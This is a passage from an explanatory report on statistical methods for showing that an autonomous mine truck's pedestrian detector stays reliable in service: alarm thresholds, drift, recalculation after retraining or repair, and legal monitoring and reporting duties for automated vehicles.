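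A threshold of two would catch the bad detector sooner, with a 71 per cent chance each month. But a detector that only just meets its claim would then trigger a false alarm about once a year, and managers who have seen several false alarms may start to explain away the next one. The mine has to choose the threshold before the release, because once the trucks are hauling ore with the new detector, everyone involved has a reason to dismiss the third miss. The engineers should also write down who can stop the fleet without asking anyone else, and keep the previous detector installed so that they can switch back in minutes.

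### Detecting drift and recalculating after changes

Conditions in the mine can change even if the detector stays the same. The engineers can compare each month's mix of light, dust, rain and routes with the mix in the record, and adjust the failure bound as they would for a move to a new site.

A change in how people behave takes longer to detect, because there are fewer encounters than cycles. Earlier, people crouching or partly hidden made up 3 per cent of encounters, and doubling that share was enough to bring the detector to its claimed limit. The fleet has only about nine such encounters in six months. With an alarm threshold of 15 over that period, the engineers would have a 79 per cent chance of noticing a doubling and a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm. They could get an answer sooner by using the location tags to track where people walk, instead of waiting for them to meet a truck.

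Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the reliability calculation as evidence accumulates, including after software updates and shifts in conditions. A result from before a significant update applies to the new version only if the engineers can defend the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Otherwise, the horizon starts again from zero. If the mine retrained the detector every three months, no version would accumulate more than 75,000 hours, and at 80 per cent prior confidence the horizon would never exceed about two months. Bishop and colleagues note that engineers of critical systems have traditionally avoided changes for this reason.

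### After a failure and a repair

Even a fleet that meets its target will eventually have a dangerous failure. At a rate of exactly one dangerous failure per million hours, the mine's trucks have a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous failure within about four months and a 50 per cent chance within about 28 months.

A single failure destroys the argument for a long horizon. It proves that the trucks had at least one dangerous fault, and the sceptic can then assume they are very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because it matches what people do when a supposedly faultless product fails. They take it out of service, then either repair it or show that the fault is rare enough to accept. This seems right for a failure in the first months. After millions of hours, treating one failure as proof that the trucks are nearly useless would be an overreaction, and the engineers need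 a calculation that allows for failures.

The rule that Littlewood later recommended, to treat the repaired system as new and count only the clean operation since the repair, sounds as strict as possible. Littlewood and Wright had already shown that it can be too lenient, because it also discards the failure. They worked on the statistical testing of a reactor protection system that had to show, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most one in a thousand demands. That takes 4,602 clean demands. If one failure occurs, the same claim takes 6,635 demands in total, so the number still needed after the repair depends on when the failure happened. The last column of the table is for a different claim, a 99 per cent probability of no failures in the next 46 demands, which also takes 4,602 clean demands at the start:

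| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Counting from zero | Littlewood and Wright, claim about the failure probability | Littlewood and Wright, claim about the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

An early failure is evidence that the system is poor, and a tester who restarts the count from zero after every failure ignores it. That tester will also pass any system if the tests go on for long enough. With the claim about future demands, the next test is always longer than the first, even if the failure came on its last demand. Littlewood and Wright prefer that claim for safety-critical systems, partly for this reason.

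Showing that the mine's target is met at 95% confidence takes 3.0 million hours with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. If a truck fails dangerously after 300,000 hours, the engineers need 4.4 million failure-free hours after the repair, not 3.0 million. If it fails after 2.5 million hours, they need only 2.2 million more by the same calculation. But a late failure does not make the repair any more trustworthy, so it is sensible to require either the calculated figure or a fresh 3.0 million hours, whichever is larger.

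Littlewood and Wright assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged, giving no credit for removing the fault because its contribution may have been tiny. But they admit that their model is not conservative enough, because a bad repair could introduce a new fault with no limit on its effect. This weakness is serious for a learned detector, which is usually repaired by another round of training. Bishop and colleagues warn that successive repairs to such a system might just make its failure probability go up and down. The mine should therefore use the formula only if it can also show that the retrained detector is no worse than the old one. Otherwise, it should apply the larger requirement as a minimum.

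The required totals also depend on the prior. Littlewood and Wright treat all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad recalculated the totals for the claim about the next 46 demands, keeping only a few of the beliefs in that prior and taking the worst case for the rest. In one version, the total rises from 4,602 to 46,861 demands with no failures, and from 9,229 to 52,320 with one failure. In some other versions, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure is enough to support the claim. An assessor who uses the smaller totals is relying on a prior chosen for convenience.

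### Legal duties to monitor and report

Road vehicle regulators have also started to require evidence from service. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, and must continuously monitor and report its performance after release, according to UN News (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that vehicles must store safety-relevant data and that the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

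The draft also required a structured safety case and reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that the drafts rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. The quality of the monitoring therefore matters a great deal, but much of the detail was still undecided shortly before the vote. A May 2026 list of further work, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds" and how to carry out in-service monitoring. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, which seems accurate.

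Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The forum adopted two regulations under separate treaties, which may explain the difference.

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to report serious events promptly. Manufacturers must also report every year on whether performance in service agrees with the assessment made before approval, which is close to what a safety case needs. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and lets it demand information from the companies responsible. Most of the detail depends on secondary legislation, and in 2025 the government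 planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

US federal rules require the least analysis. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days, but it does not require a safety case. The reports leave out mileage, so a regulator cannot use them alone to check whether a company has expanded its fleet faster than its record supports.
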